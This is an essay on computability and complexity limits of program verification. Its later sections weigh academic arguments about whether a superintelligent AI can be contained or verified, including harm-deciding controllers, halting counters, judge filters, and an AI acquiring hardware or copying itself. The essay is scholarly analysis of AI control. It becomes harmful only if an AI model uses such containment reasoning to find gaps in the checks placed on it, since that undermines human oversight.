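# How hard it is to verify programs and machines: undecidability, limits of time and memory, and the regress of verifiers

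## What it means to verify a program, and two ways it can be out of reach

Program verification means establishing that a program meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers, whereas testing checks only some cases. Two fields describe how hard verification is. Computability theory, which began in the 1930s, deals with questions that no algorithm can answer in general, however long it runs. Complexity theory, which took shape in the 1960s, deals with questions that an algorithm can answer, though sometimes not in a practical amount of time. These two limits rest on different assumptions, though people often confuse them. Only the first requires a machine with unlimited memory.

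### Programs, specifications and verifiers

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine follows step by step, and its input is the data it starts from. A specification is a precisely stated requirement that the program must meet. A verifier is any procedure, person or machine that gives a verdict on whether the program meets its specification. Logicians write M ⊨ φ for "program M satisfies specification φ". *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, an essay on the theory behind software verification, treats asking whether M ⊨ φ holds as the most general form of verification.

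Here is a ten-line program, adapted from an example in that essay:

```
 1  define prime(k):
 2      for d from 2 to k - 1:
 3          if d divides k: return no
 4      return yes
 5  read n
 6  if n is odd or n < 4: stop
 7  for a from 2 to n - 2:
 8      if prime(a) = yes and prime(n - a) = yes:
 9          stop
10  crash
```

The specification is that the program never reaches line 10, whatever whole number n it reads. Given an even number, the program looks for two primes that add up to it. With n = 10, it stops at line 9 when a reaches 3, because 3 and 7 are both prime. The program can crash only on an even number, 4 or larger, that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from the eighteenth century, is that no such number exists, and nobody has proved it.

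How hard this program is to verify depends on how many inputs the specification covers. For a single n, one can run the program and watch. If n has to fit in 32 bits, the essay reports that the program is known to be safe. For 64 bits, it reports that the question is open, although there are finitely many cases and a long enough run would settle them all. If n can be any whole number, there are infinitely many cases, and no amount of running the program can confirm that it is safe.

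A verifier is sound if it never approves a program that violates its specification, and complete if it approves every program that meets its specification. Either property is trivial to get alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. Approving the ten-line program after running it on the first thousand even numbers may well give the right verdict, but the method is unsound because it would also approve a program that crashes only on the thousand-and-first. A verifier that rejects any program whose loops it cannot analyse may be sound, but it is incomplete because some of the programs it rejects will meet their specifications.

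### A computer with unlimited memory

To prove that no algorithm can do a certain job, one needs a definition of "algorithm". *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) supplied one by describing a very simple machine. The machine has a finite number of internal conditions and a tape divided into squares, each of which holds one symbol or none. It scans one square at a time. Its current condition and the symbol on that square determine its next move, in which it may write or erase a symbol, shift one square left or right, and change its condition.

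A Turing machine is far clumsier than a real computer, and its only advantage is unlimited memory, because its tape never runs out. Nearly all computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis that no computer anyone could physically build can solve a problem that a Turing machine cannot. The thesis is a conjecture about the world, with no known counterexample and no mathematical proof.

Turing also showed how to turn a machine's table of rules into a whole number. For example, the machine that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 without end becomes a 47-digit number. Since machines can take numbers as input, they can also take descriptions of other machines. Turing used this to design a universal machine, which reads the description of any other machine and carries out the same computation. An automatic verifier relies on the same idea, because it takes other programs as input.

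A *decision problem* is a yes-or-no question about each member of a class of instances. It is *decidable* if some algorithm stops and gives the right answer on every instance. For example, "Does program M finish on input x within ten steps?" is decidable, because one can simulate ten steps and check whether M has finished.

A problem is *semi-decidable* if some algorithm stops and answers "yes" whenever the answer is yes, but may run for ever when the answer is no. One example is whether program M can reach line 10 on some input. An algorithm can run M on the first input for one step, then on the first two inputs for two steps each, then on the first three for three steps each, and so on. If any input leads to line 10, the search will eventually find it. If none does, the search runs for ever without ever showing that no such input exists.

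A problem is *undecidable* if no algorithm gives the right answer on every instance. Whether a program with unlimited memory can reach a given line is semi-decidable but undecidable. The undecidability follows from the halting theorem, the result that no algorithm can determine for every program and input whether the run will ever end. So a search that runs long enough will find any violation of a "never reach this line" requirement, but no general method can confirm that a program has no violations in every case where that is true.

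Undecidability is a property of a class of instances, never of a single program. For the ten-line Goldbach program, one algorithm could print "it can crash" and another "it cannot crash". One of them is right, though nobody knows which. Decidability requires only that a correct algorithm exist, so the question about this one program is decidable in a trivial and useless way. The same is true of any finite list of programs, because a table of the right answers counts as an algorithm. The Goldbach program is hard to verify because nobody has found a proof, not because the question is undecidable.

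According to *What does "Undecidable" mean, anyway*, a newsletter explainer for non-specialists, programmers can tell, without running them, whether a great many programs will finish. They can also write whole families of programs under restrictions that guarantee an end. Undecidability, which is often misread as meaning that nobody can ever tell, means that no method works for every program, so programmers have to spend effort on a new one and may still fail.

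### Cost as a function of size

Computer scientists measure the complexity of a task by the number of simple operations it takes (Mole 2025, *Computational Complexity*). That number grows with the size of the instance, so they write it as a function T(n), where n is usually the length of the instance in bits. Unless stated otherwise, T(n) is the *worst case*, the number of operations needed for the hardest instance of size n. Typical instances may need far fewer.

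How fast the number of steps grows with the input size n matters more than the speed of the machine. At a billion operations per second and n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps finishes in a millisecond. One that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about forty trillion years, and a computer a thousand times faster would still need forty billion. A problem is *intractable* if it is decidable but the time or memory needed grows too fast for large instances to be solved in practice. By convention, theorists draw the line at polynomial growth, meaning that some fixed power of n bounds the time or memory needed.

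The convention has a good technical reason. Hartmanis and Stearns proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms* (1965) that speeding a machine up by a constant factor leaves its complexity classes unchanged, and that a one-tape Turing machine needs at most roughly the square of the time a multi-tape machine needs. The square of a polynomial is still a polynomial, so "polynomial time" means the same thing on both kinds of machine.

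A complexity class is a set of problems that machines can solve within a given limit on time or memory. Five classes cover most verification problems. In the table, a "simple program" has no loops or function calls, so each of its lines runs at most once.

| Class | What puts a problem in it | A verification question in it |
|---|---|---|
| P | An algorithm solves it in polynomial time | Does this simple program reach line L on this input? |
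| NP | Every "yes" has short evidence that one can check in polynomial time | Does this simple program reach line L on some input? |
| coNP | Every "no" has short evidence of that kind | Does this simple program avoid line L on every input? |
| PSPACE | An algorithm solves it with a polynomial amount of memory, in any amount of time | Does this program, which has loops but only n bits of memory, ever reach line L? |
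| EXPTIME | An algorithm solves it in a number of steps that is 2 to the power of some polynomial in n | Does this program, with unlimited memory, reach line L within N steps? |

We can answer the question in P by running the program. For the question in NP, we can't simply try every input, because a program that reads n bits has 2ⁿ possible inputs, too many to try when n is large. But if someone produces an input that leads to line L, a single run confirms it, so that input is the short evidence. The coNP question, whether all inputs are safe, is verification proper. A single unsafe input is short evidence that the answer is no, but when the answer is yes, no comparably short proof is known to exist in all cases.

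We can answer the PSPACE question by simulating the program while storing only its current configuration and a step counter. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ configurations, so a run of more than 2ⁿ steps must have repeated one and will loop forever. The EXPTIME question takes a lot of computation because a large number can be written in few digits. Writing N = 10³⁰ takes only 31 digits, but checking by simulation could take 10³⁰ steps.

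Every problem in P is also in NP and in coNP. Both classes lie inside PSPACE, because a machine can try each possible piece of evidence in turn, reusing the same memory. PSPACE lies inside EXPTIME by the count of configurations just given.

Theorists compare the difficulty of two problems with a *reduction*, a quick translation that turns each instance of problem A into an instance of problem B with the same answer. A fast method for B then gives a fast method for A, so B is at least as hard as A. For example, a simple program can read six bits, evaluate the formula ((a and b) or c) and (not d) and (e or f), in which each letter stands for true or false, and crash if the result is true. This program can crash exactly when some choice of the six values makes the formula true. The same construction works for any such formula. Deciding whether some choice of values makes a formula true is SAT,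 the best-known problem in NP, so a fast verifier for simple programs would also solve SAT quickly. Reductions are used in the same way to prove undecidability, because if A is undecidable and reduces to B, then B is undecidable too.

A problem is *complete for a class* if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. Complete problems are therefore among the hardest in their class. For example, a polynomial-time method for one NP-complete problem would put all of NP inside P. SAT is NP-complete, and the last four questions in the table are complete for their classes. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the completeness of a verifier.

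### Limits with a proof and limits without one

Undecidability is a theorem, so no future discovery about algorithms will remove it, as long as the problem covers programs with unlimited memory.

P and EXPTIME are also provably different, and the proof goes back to Hartmanis and Stearns. They considered machines that print endless sequences of 0s and 1s, and asked which sequences a machine can print if it has T(n) steps to produce the first n digits. Those sequences can be listed in order, and a new machine can work out the first digit of the first sequence, the second digit of the second and so on, printing the opposite digit each time. Its output differs from every sequence on the list, so no machine can print it within the time limit T, though the new machine can print it with more time.

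Hartmanis and Stearns showed that if T(n)²/U(n) tends to zero, machines can compute some sequences within the larger time budget U(n) that none can compute within T(n). For T(n) = 2ⁿ and U(n) = 2³ⁿ, the ratio is 2⁻ⁿ, so the condition holds. Theorists later proved the corresponding result for yes-or-no questions, now known as the time hierarchy theorem. Some questions can therefore be solved in 2³ⁿ steps but not in 2ⁿ. Because 2ⁿ outgrows every polynomial, these questions are in EXPTIME but not in P. The EXPTIME-complete question in the table must also be outside P, so no verifier can answer every instance of it in polynomial time.

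P is smaller than EXPTIME, so at least one of the steps from P to NP, from NP to PSPACE and from PSPACE to EXPTIME must be a real increase, but nobody knows which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes the conjecture that P is smaller than NP as often regarded as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science. Nobody has proved that conjecture, or that P differs from PSPACE, or that NP differs from coNP.

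No fast method can verify every simple program if P differs from NP, or every program with n bits of memory if P differs from PSPACE. Most researchers expect both conditions to be true, and decades of failed attempts to find fast algorithms for these problems are decent evidence. But neither condition has been proved, so these limits are less certain than the halting theorem. Many of the limits that apply to finite machines depend on unproved assumptions of this kind.

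### From Turing to complexity theory

The theory grew out of David Hilbert's request for a procedure that would determine the truth of any formal mathematical statement. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Turing independently showed that no such procedure exists. Turing's paper proves that no general process can tell, from a machine's description number, whether the machine will go on printing digits for ever; it does not mention halting. In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, which *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* quotes, Turing said, "It was essential in these theoretical arguments that the memory should be infinite." He regarded the ACE, an electronic computer then being designed, as a practical version of the same machine. In a BBC radio discussion in 1952, his former teacher Max Newman objected that a solution is worth little unless it arrives within a reasonable time, and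 Turing agreed that time was the real technical difficulty. A general theory of that difficulty came only in 1965, when Hartmanis and Stearns started from Turing's division of sequences into computable and noncomputable ones and sorted the computable ones by how long a machine needs to print them.

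## What the undecidability theorems assume

Several researchers have argued from the halting theorem that nobody could ever verify a sufficiently advanced AI. Whether they are right depends on the theorem's assumptions, which are easiest to see in its proof.

### The halting theorem

Suppose someone has written a program H that takes the text of any program p and any input x, always stops, and correctly reports whether p would stop on x. Using H as a component, one can write another program, D:

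```
1  read p
2  if H(p, p) = "stops": loop for ever
3  if H(p, p) = "runs for ever": stop
```

D uses H to find out what p would do if given its own text as input, and then does the opposite. Giving a program its own text is ordinary. A compiler, for example, can translate its own source code.

Suppose D runs on its own text. H always stops, so it must report either that D stops on this input or that D runs for ever. If H reports that D stops, line 2 sends D into an endless loop. If H reports that D runs for ever, line 3 makes D stop. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program H can exist.

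This is diagonalisation again, the method that Hartmanis and Stearns used on running times. The table here shows which programs (the rows) stop when given which programs' texts (the columns). D does the opposite of every entry on the diagonal, so it matches none of the rows.

D is a counterexample only to the particular H inside it. Someone could add a special case to H that handles D correctly, but the result would be a new program, and a new D built around that program would be a counterexample to it. The proof shows that every candidate fails on some program, but not how often it fails or whether it fails on any program that people would want to use.

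### Rice's theorem

Most specifications concern what a program outputs, not just whether it stops. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the undecidability of halting to these specifications. He proved that a property is undecidable if it depends only on which output, if any, a program gives on each input, and if some programs have the property and others lack it.

Take the property of computing squares, meaning that the program outputs y² for every whole number y. Let q be a program that does this. For any program M and any input w, one can write the following:

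```
1  read y
2  run M on w and ignore the result
3  output q(y)
```

If M stops on w, this program always reaches line 3 and outputs y². If M runs for ever on w, the program never gets past line 2 and outputs nothing. So it computes squares exactly when M stops on w. A verifier that could tell, for every program, whether it computes squares could therefore tell whether M stops on w. By the halting theorem, no such verifier exists.

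The argument about squares also works for any other property that some program q has and a program with no output lacks. If the program with no output has the property, one can apply the argument to the opposite property, because a method that decides either decides both.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, calls these properties semantic because they concern what a program does, not how it does it. Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of the program's text, some of which are easy to decide, such as whether a Turing machine has exactly 100 states. It also doesn't cover limits on time and memory. Adding useless steps to a program slows it down without changing its answers, so two programs with the same behaviour may differ in whether they meet a deadline. A property that Rice's theorem doesn't cover may still be undecidable, but proving this requires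 another method.

### What the proofs take for granted

The two proofs rely on four assumptions about the programs, the machine, the inputs and the verifier.

| Assumption | Where it matters | What becomes possible without it |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier must handle arbitrary programs | Its instances include D and the three-line programs in the proof of Rice's theorem | A method can cover a family of programs that designers have made easy to analyse |
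| Memory and running time have no limit | M may use any amount of tape and run for any number of steps before it stops | One can simulate a run until it ends, reaches the limit or repeats a configuration |
| Inputs have no limit | A semantic property concerns a program's output on infinitely many inputs | If every run ends, one can run the program on every input |
| The verifier must always answer, and always correctly | Whatever H reports about D is wrong | A verifier can be sound if it may reject some good programs or give no verdict |

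Removing a single assumption doesn't always help. Limiting the inputs has no effect by itself, because it is undecidable whether a program with unlimited memory stops on one fixed input. (One can write w into the text of M, so varying the program has the same effect as varying the input.) A fixed limit on memory is enough, even for a program that reads an endless stream of data, because one can work out which of its finitely many configurations it can reach.

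### "Will this program harm humans?"

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the halting theorem to a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. They assume the best case, in which people can define harm precisely. They imagine a function Harm(R, D), which determines whether program R will harm humans when it runs on input D, and a function Control(R, D), which blocks R if it will harm humans and otherwise lets it run.

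The proof that Harm is impossible uses a program called HaltHarm. It takes a Turing machine T and an input I, runs T on I, and then calls a routine, HarmHumans(), that harms humans in a finite amount of time. Running T harms nobody, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world. So HaltHarm harms humans if and only if T halts on I. A version of Harm that was right about every program would solve the halting problem, so it can't exist. Control is impossible for the same reason.

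This is correct as a theorem about arbitrary programs. To extend it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, that its input may include anything a universal machine can execute, and that its language contains HarmHumans(). They also reject restricting the programs to avoid undecidability. In their view, formal verification is possible only for highly restricted programs and inputs, while a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change needs a general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input.

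The following month, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which accepts that no procedure can check every program for safety but notes that designers study particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable, and engineers have formally verified an operating system. CSER also questions the premise that a superintelligence may run arbitrary subroutines, arguing that engineers could build one that does not. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, so a capable system would choose subroutines that are likely to finish and to help. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program in principle, yet we don't conclude from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

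I think the reply is right that the theorem doesn't rule out safe designs, but "particular programs" is not quite a full answer.

A Python interpreter is a particular program too, but no algorithm can tell, for every script it might receive, whether running that script will delete a file. The question remains undecidable for a fixed program if that program executes any code it receives as input.

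The premise of Alfonseca and colleagues is not enough by itself to make harm undecidable either. Suppose the interpreter's designers leave out every instruction that can delete a file. The interpreter can still carry out any computation, and for many scripts nobody can tell whether they will finish, but it will never delete a file. Undecidability carries over from halting to harm only if the end of an arbitrary computation can trigger the harmful action. Designers can withhold a well-defined action such as deleting files. Harm to humans is much harder to rule out because nobody has a complete list of the outputs that might cause it. This is a problem of specifying harm, which the theorem assumes has already been solved.

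Alfonseca and colleagues also define containment more strictly than people usually do. They call a machine containable if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise, so the strategy must be both sound and complete, in the terms used for verifiers. They conclude that the best one can hope for is a small but positive error rate, but all the errors can be on the safe side. A controller that runs a program only after finding a proof that it is harmless will never let a harmful one through. It will block some harmless programs, perhaps including very useful ones, and the theorem shows only that some loss of this kind is unavoidable.

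Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can decide whether a machine is superintelligent. Fox objects that intelligence probably depends on speed. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each query, people would have thought it less intelligent even if the answers had been the same. If intelligence does depend on speed, it is not a semantic property, and Rice's theorem does not apply to it. The objection does not affect the result about harm, because HaltHarm reduces the halting problem directly to the problem of deciding harm.

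*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) makes a recent version of the argument from universality. It uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will show undecidable behaviour, and it presumes that human-level general AI would have to be that expressive. Some behaviour of the interpreter without a delete instruction is also undecidable, yet one can still prove that the interpreter meets a particular specification.

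### True statements without a proof

CSER compares verification with mathematics, where no procedure settles every statement but some statements, such as Pythagoras' theorem, can still be proved. The comparison also suggests a limit on verification, because some true statements about particular programs have no proof in a given theory. A theory here is a fixed set of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can list one after another. It is sound if it proves only true statements.

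Suppose a sound theory could prove, for every program that runs forever, that it does so. Then one could determine whether any program stops by running it while listing the theory's proofs, until either the program stopped or a proof that it runs forever appeared. The halting theorem rules this out, so for every sound theory there is at least one program that runs forever but can't be proved to do so in that theory. A stronger sound theory may prove it for that program, but will miss others. Designers therefore can't count on every safe program having a proof of safety, and have to choose a program that has one.

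In the preprint *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) argues that the gap is much wider. The Kolmogorov complexity of a bit string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, while the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. Hasan encodes each interaction with an AI system as a string x that contains the input, the output and the policy the output should comply with.

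He assumes a sound theory whose proofs a computer can list, and which can express both "x complies" and "x has complexity greater than n". He also assumes that, for infinitely many lengths, at least some fixed fraction of the strings of that length comply. He shows that, for large enough n, the theory never proves that a specific string both complies and has complexity greater than n. If it did, a short program could search the theory's proofs for the first such statement and print the string it names. The program would need only a fixed search routine and the number n, which takes about log n bits. The string would then have a description much shorter than n bits, which contradicts the proved statement.

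Hasan infers from this that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above any given complexity. The inference fails, because a theory may be able to prove that x complies without being able to prove that x is complex. For example, if the policy is that an output must begin with a zero, about half of all outputs comply. Many of these are complex, and a checker can confirm that each one complies by reading a single bit. The theory can't prove that the string is complex, but a user who only wants to know whether the output complies doesn't need that proof.

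### Programs that always halt

Another response to the halting theorem is to allow only programs that halt. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) agree that nobody can verify arbitrary AI models, and argue that developers should build the guarantee into the system's architecture. They assume a judge, a function that takes a model's input and output and returns true or false. They call a model aligned if the judge returns true for its output on every input.

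An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic between input and output, so it always halts. If its input is L bits long, alignment is decidable, because one can run the network on each of the 2^L possible inputs and apply the judge to each result. For realistic inputs, 2^L is far too many to check.

Loops can remove the guarantee of halting. A language model writes its text piece by piece until it produces an end marker, which it might never do, so developers cap the number of pieces. An AI agent runs the model inside another loop, which may have no cap. The most autonomous agents that Melo and colleagues describe can also write and run their own code, which brings them close to the machine that Alfonseca and colleagues considered. Melo and colleagues propose a counter for the whole system that would force it into a final state after a set number of steps.

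They also make a more general claim, that once it is decidable whether a system halts, its other properties become decidable too. This is false. For any machine M, consider the following program:

```
1  read a whole number k
2  run M for k steps
3  if M has halted: output "forbidden"
4  otherwise: output "allowed"
```

This program always halts, since it never runs M for more than k steps. But it outputs "forbidden" on some input exactly when M eventually halts. If M halts after a billion steps, the program outputs "allowed" for every k below a billion and "forbidden" for all other k. An algorithm that could tell, for every program of this form, whether it ever outputs "forbidden" would solve the halting problem. So the question is undecidable, even though all these programs always halt.

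The neural network is decidable because its inputs are bounded. If k can have at most L bits, its largest value is 2^L − 1, and a single run with that value shows whether the program ever outputs "forbidden". Without a limit on k, the question is only semi-decidable.

The counter that Melo and colleagues propose works if its limit is the same for every input. A system that stops within N steps can read only a limited amount of data, so only a limited number of inputs can make a difference, and it is possible to check them all. The four-line program always halts, but it has no such limit because it runs longer when k is larger. Knowing that a program always halts is therefore not enough to make a check of all cases possible.

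Melo and colleagues also propose a filter that avoids checking 2^L inputs. The system runs the judge on each output before releasing it, and replaces any output the judge rejects with a fixed one that the judge approves. This filter would change the four-line program's "forbidden" to "allowed". A one-line proof shows that the filtered program never outputs "forbidden", whatever M is and however large k is. Halting matters because the judge can only assess an output once the program has produced it. The filter makes each run slower, may make the system less accurate, and is only as good as the judge. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice.

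### One finite machine or all of them

In 1950, Boris Trakhtenbrot proved an undecidability theorem about finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses it against Melo and colleagues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with some relations between them, such as a group of people and the relation "is taller than". A first-order sentence describes a structure using "for every object", "there is an object", "and", "or" and "not".

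Some sentences are not true in any finite structure. One example is "everyone is shorter than someone else", combined with the usual rules for "shorter than". In any finite group of people, someone is tallest or tied for tallest, so the sentence can only be true of an infinite group. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can tell, for every first-order sentence, whether it is true in some finite structure.

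The proof is another reduction from halting. For any Turing machine M, one can write a sentence that describes a complete record of a halting run of M, as a table with a row for each moment and a column for each square of the tape. The sentence requires that the top row shows M's starting configuration, that each later row follows from the one above by M's rules, and that M has halted in some row. If M halts after 50 steps, the record of those steps is a finite structure in which the sentence is true. If M never halts, no finite table makes the sentence true, because every row would show a stage of M's run, and M hasn't halted at any stage. An algorithm that could always tell whether such a finite table exists would solve the halting problem.

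Checking whether a sentence is true in one given finite structure is easy in principle, since one can go through all its objects. Whether the sentence is true in some finite structure is only semi-decidable, because there is no limit on how large a structure one may have to check. The size of the structure plays the same role here as the number k in the program that always halts.

A guarantee that a system is safe on every possible finite configuration of hardware has this form, and Gumbau Mezquita concludes that restricting AI to finite, halting machines does not remove the difficulty. He concedes that exhaustive search can decide whether any one fixed finite structure is safe. But he argues that a general AI may modify itself, so the guarantee would have to hold for whatever finite configuration it produces next.

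This argument doesn't work for the user of one machine. If the machine has n bits of memory, including its disks, whatever the program writes over its own code must fit into those n bits, so an exhaustive search of the 2ⁿ configurations would already cover the rewritten program. If the system can acquire more hardware or copy itself to other computers, the analysis has to include that hardware, and the number of configurations may become enormous. It remains finite as long as there is some limit to the hardware the system could ever obtain. Trakhtenbrot's theorem becomes relevant only when there is no such limit.

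A developer may want a guarantee without such a limit, such as that a program works correctly on machines of every size. People do prove such guarantees. For example, a proof that a sorting routine puts any list in order covers lists of every length. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out any method that would settle all such questions, and CSER's point about particular programs applies here as it did to Rice's theorem.

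For a single finite machine, Gumbau Mezquita's remaining objection is that the check is, in the worst case, at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

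## What changes when time and memory are finite

Whether a machine with a fixed amount of memory will halt is decidable. The short proof also shows why the answer may still take too long to compute.

### Halting with n bits of memory

Suppose a deterministic machine has n bits of memory in total, counting its registers, its disks and the record of which instruction comes next, and receives no input after it starts. Its current configuration determines the next one, so if it ever returns to one of its 2ⁿ possible configurations, it will repeat the same loop forever.

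A deterministic machine whose entire state fits in n bits has at most 2ⁿ possible configurations. If it is still running after 2ⁿ steps, it has been through 2ⁿ + 1 configurations, counting the one it started in, so it must have repeated one and will never halt. Running the machine for 2ⁿ steps is therefore enough to decide whether it halts. With three bits, that is eight steps.

This takes little memory. A step counter that goes up to 2ⁿ needs about n bits, so running an n-bit machine beside its counter takes about 2n bits, plus a small fixed amount for the simulating program. For a 400-bit machine, that is little more than 100 bytes.

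The time is the problem. The table assumes 10¹⁸ steps a second, which is hundreds of millions of times faster than a single processor.

| Bits of memory | Configurations | Time to run through all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | About a second |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Two weeks |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40,000 years |
| 400 | 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ | 8 × 10⁹⁴ years |

Each additional bit of memory doubles the time needed to check every configuration of a machine. A laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory has about 70 billion bits, so the number of possible configurations has about 20 billion digits.

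Knowing that a program must eventually halt can be useless in practice. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* points out that a programmer can make any program halt by giving each loop a counter that stops it after 2¹⁰⁰ rounds, without changing what the program does on a real computer. At 10¹⁸ rounds a second, a single such counter would take 40,000 years to run out.

### How many steps physics allows

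A computer a thousand times faster can run through the configurations of a machine with only ten more bits. Physics also limits how fast computers can get. According to the Margolus–Levitin theorem, a physical system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible level, needs at least h/4E seconds to change into a fully distinguishable state, where h is Planck's constant. Flipping a bit is such a change, so the available energy limits the number of operations per second. *Black Hole Computers*, an article on the physics of computation, describes experimental quantum computers that already work at this limit, storing bits on protons and flipping them with magnetic fields. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't raise the limit, because each then runs proportionately slower.

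*Computational Capacity of the Universe* (Lloyd, 2002) applied this limit to all the matter that can have affected us since the big bang. If the universe has density ρ and age t, and light travels at speed c, that matter occupies a volume of about c³t³ and has energy of about ρc²·c³t³. Multiplying this energy by t and dividing by ħ (h/2π) gives ρc⁵t⁴/ħ operations. With a density of about 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic metre and an age of about 10¹⁰ years, this comes to about 10¹²⁰. A 400-bit machine has 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ configurations, so all the matter in the observable universe, working since the big bang, could not quite have stepped through them all.

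The estimate is rough because Lloyd leaves out factors such as 2π. He reports that including them gives about 10¹²³, but an extra factor of a thousand only raises the limit from 400 bits to 410. He also estimates, erring on the high side, that all the computers ever built had performed about 2 × 10³¹ operations by 2002. At one operation per step, that would have been enough for a machine of 104 bits.

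These figures limit only methods that go through every configuration. No computer could ever finish running a 400-bit counter that starts at zero, adds one at each step and halts when every bit is 1. Yet anyone who reads the counter's instructions can tell that it halts, and after exactly how many steps.

### Predicting a program without running it

Computer scientists study whether a general method could do for every program what a reader can do for the counter. They call the problem *bounded halting*. Given a program M, an input x and a number t, the task is to decide whether M halts on x within t steps. Running M for t steps gives the answer, so the question is whether there is always a way to find it sooner.

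Suppose someone has a predictor, B, that answers every question of this kind correctly. Suppose also that when t is a trillion and the program is of ordinary length, B never needs more than half a trillion steps. Using B as a component, one can write a program C:

```
1  read p
2  if B(p, p, 1 trillion) = "halts in time": loop for ever
3  otherwise: halt
```

When C runs on its own text, reading and copying the text takes a negligible number of steps, and B takes at most half a trillion. If B predicts that C halts in time, C loops forever. If B predicts that C does not halt in time, C halts with nearly half a trillion steps to spare. B is wrong in both cases, so no such predictor exists.

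This is the proof of the halting theorem with a time limit added. A correct predictor can avoid the contradiction only by being slow. If B uses nearly all of the trillion steps before it answers "does not halt in time", C reaches line 3 too late, so the answer is right.

The proof shows that for every predictor that is always correct, and every t that is large compared with the length of the predictor's text, there is a program on which the predictor needs about t steps. A different predictor may recognise that program at once, so the proof doesn't show that any one program is unpredictable for everybody. Nor does it show that prediction is slow on the programs people write. It also counts steps, not seconds, so someone with a faster computer can still run the program and learn the result first. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* sums up the proof by stating that nobody can know what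 a program will do faster than by running it, which is therefore true only in a restricted sense.

Simulating M takes more steps than running it directly, because the simulating machine has to look up M's rules and update the clock at every step. In 1966, Hennie and Stearns showed how a Turing machine with several tapes can reproduce t steps of any other such machine in about t log t steps. For a trillion steps, log t is about 40. The clock argument rules out predictors that need much less than t steps, but simulation takes about t log t, so the argument doesn't rule out a method somewhat faster than simulation.

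The same overhead appears in the time hierarchy theorem. Hartmanis and Stearns originally required the larger time limit, g(n), to grow faster than the square of the smaller one, f(n). With the better simulation, it is enough that f(n) log f(n) divided by g(n) tends to zero. Machines with several tapes can then solve some yes-or-no problem in about g(n) steps that none of them can solve in about f(n) steps. The proof is another diagonal argument, and the factor log f(n) comes from the simulation's overhead.

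Simulating a machine increases memory use only by a constant factor, so the space hierarchy theorem is sharper than the time hierarchy theorem. If s(n)/S(n) tends to zero, machines with about S(n) bits of memory can solve some problems that machines with about s(n) bits can't.

Both theorems also require that a machine can work out the larger limit without exceeding it, since otherwise computing the limit would use up the time or memory allowed. This condition is necessary. Trakhtenbrot, whose theorem about finite structures appeared in the previous section, and Allan Borodin independently showed that for some strange time limits T, raising the limit to 2ᵀ does not let machines solve any more problems.

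### Writing the limit in binary or in unary

Complexity theorists measure the time or memory a problem requires relative to the length of its input, so the complexity class of bounded halting depends on how one writes the number t. A trillion takes 40 digits in binary but a trillion strokes in unary, which represents t as t strokes.

Running M for t steps takes time polynomial in t. If t is written in unary, the instance is at least t symbols long, so the problem is in P. If t is written in binary, t can be about 2 to the power of the instance's length, so the same simulation can take time exponential in that length, which puts the problem in EXPTIME.

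The binary version is also complete for EXPTIME. Every problem in EXPTIME has a machine that solves it within 2 to the power of p(n) steps, where n is the length of the input and p is a polynomial. One can alter this machine to halt when the answer is yes and loop for ever when it is no. The answer for an instance x is then yes exactly when the altered machine halts on x within the time limit. In binary, the limit is a 1 followed by p(n) zeros, so writing down the question takes only polynomial time, and the reduction is valid. Writing the limit in unary would take an exponential number of strokes, so the reduction would no longer run in polynomial time.

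A similar argument applies to memory. The problem is to decide, given a program M, an input x and a row of s blank squares, whether M halts on x using only those s squares. A simulation with a step counter decides this in polynomial memory, so the problem is in PSPACE. For any problem in PSPACE, some machine solves it using p(n) squares, where p is a polynomial. One can alter that machine in the same way and ask whether it halts within p(n) squares, which are few enough to write out in full. Halting with bounded memory is therefore PSPACE-complete.

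*Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* also infers from bounded halting that verifying a machine takes, in the worst case, at least as many steps as the machine has states, which is 2ⁿ steps for a machine with n bits. The clock argument does not establish this. Program C contains the predictor B, so C needs at least as much memory as B. If B uses more than n bits, C is not an n-bit machine, and B may still be right about every n-bit machine. If P turned out to equal PSPACE, a polynomial-time method for verifying all n-bit machines would exist.

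Theorists often model a computer with limited memory as a *linear bounded automaton*, which John Myhill introduced in 1960. It is a Turing machine whose tape is only as long as its input. With k internal states and m symbols, it has only about k·L·mᴸ configurations on an input of L squares, so one can decide whether it halts on that input.

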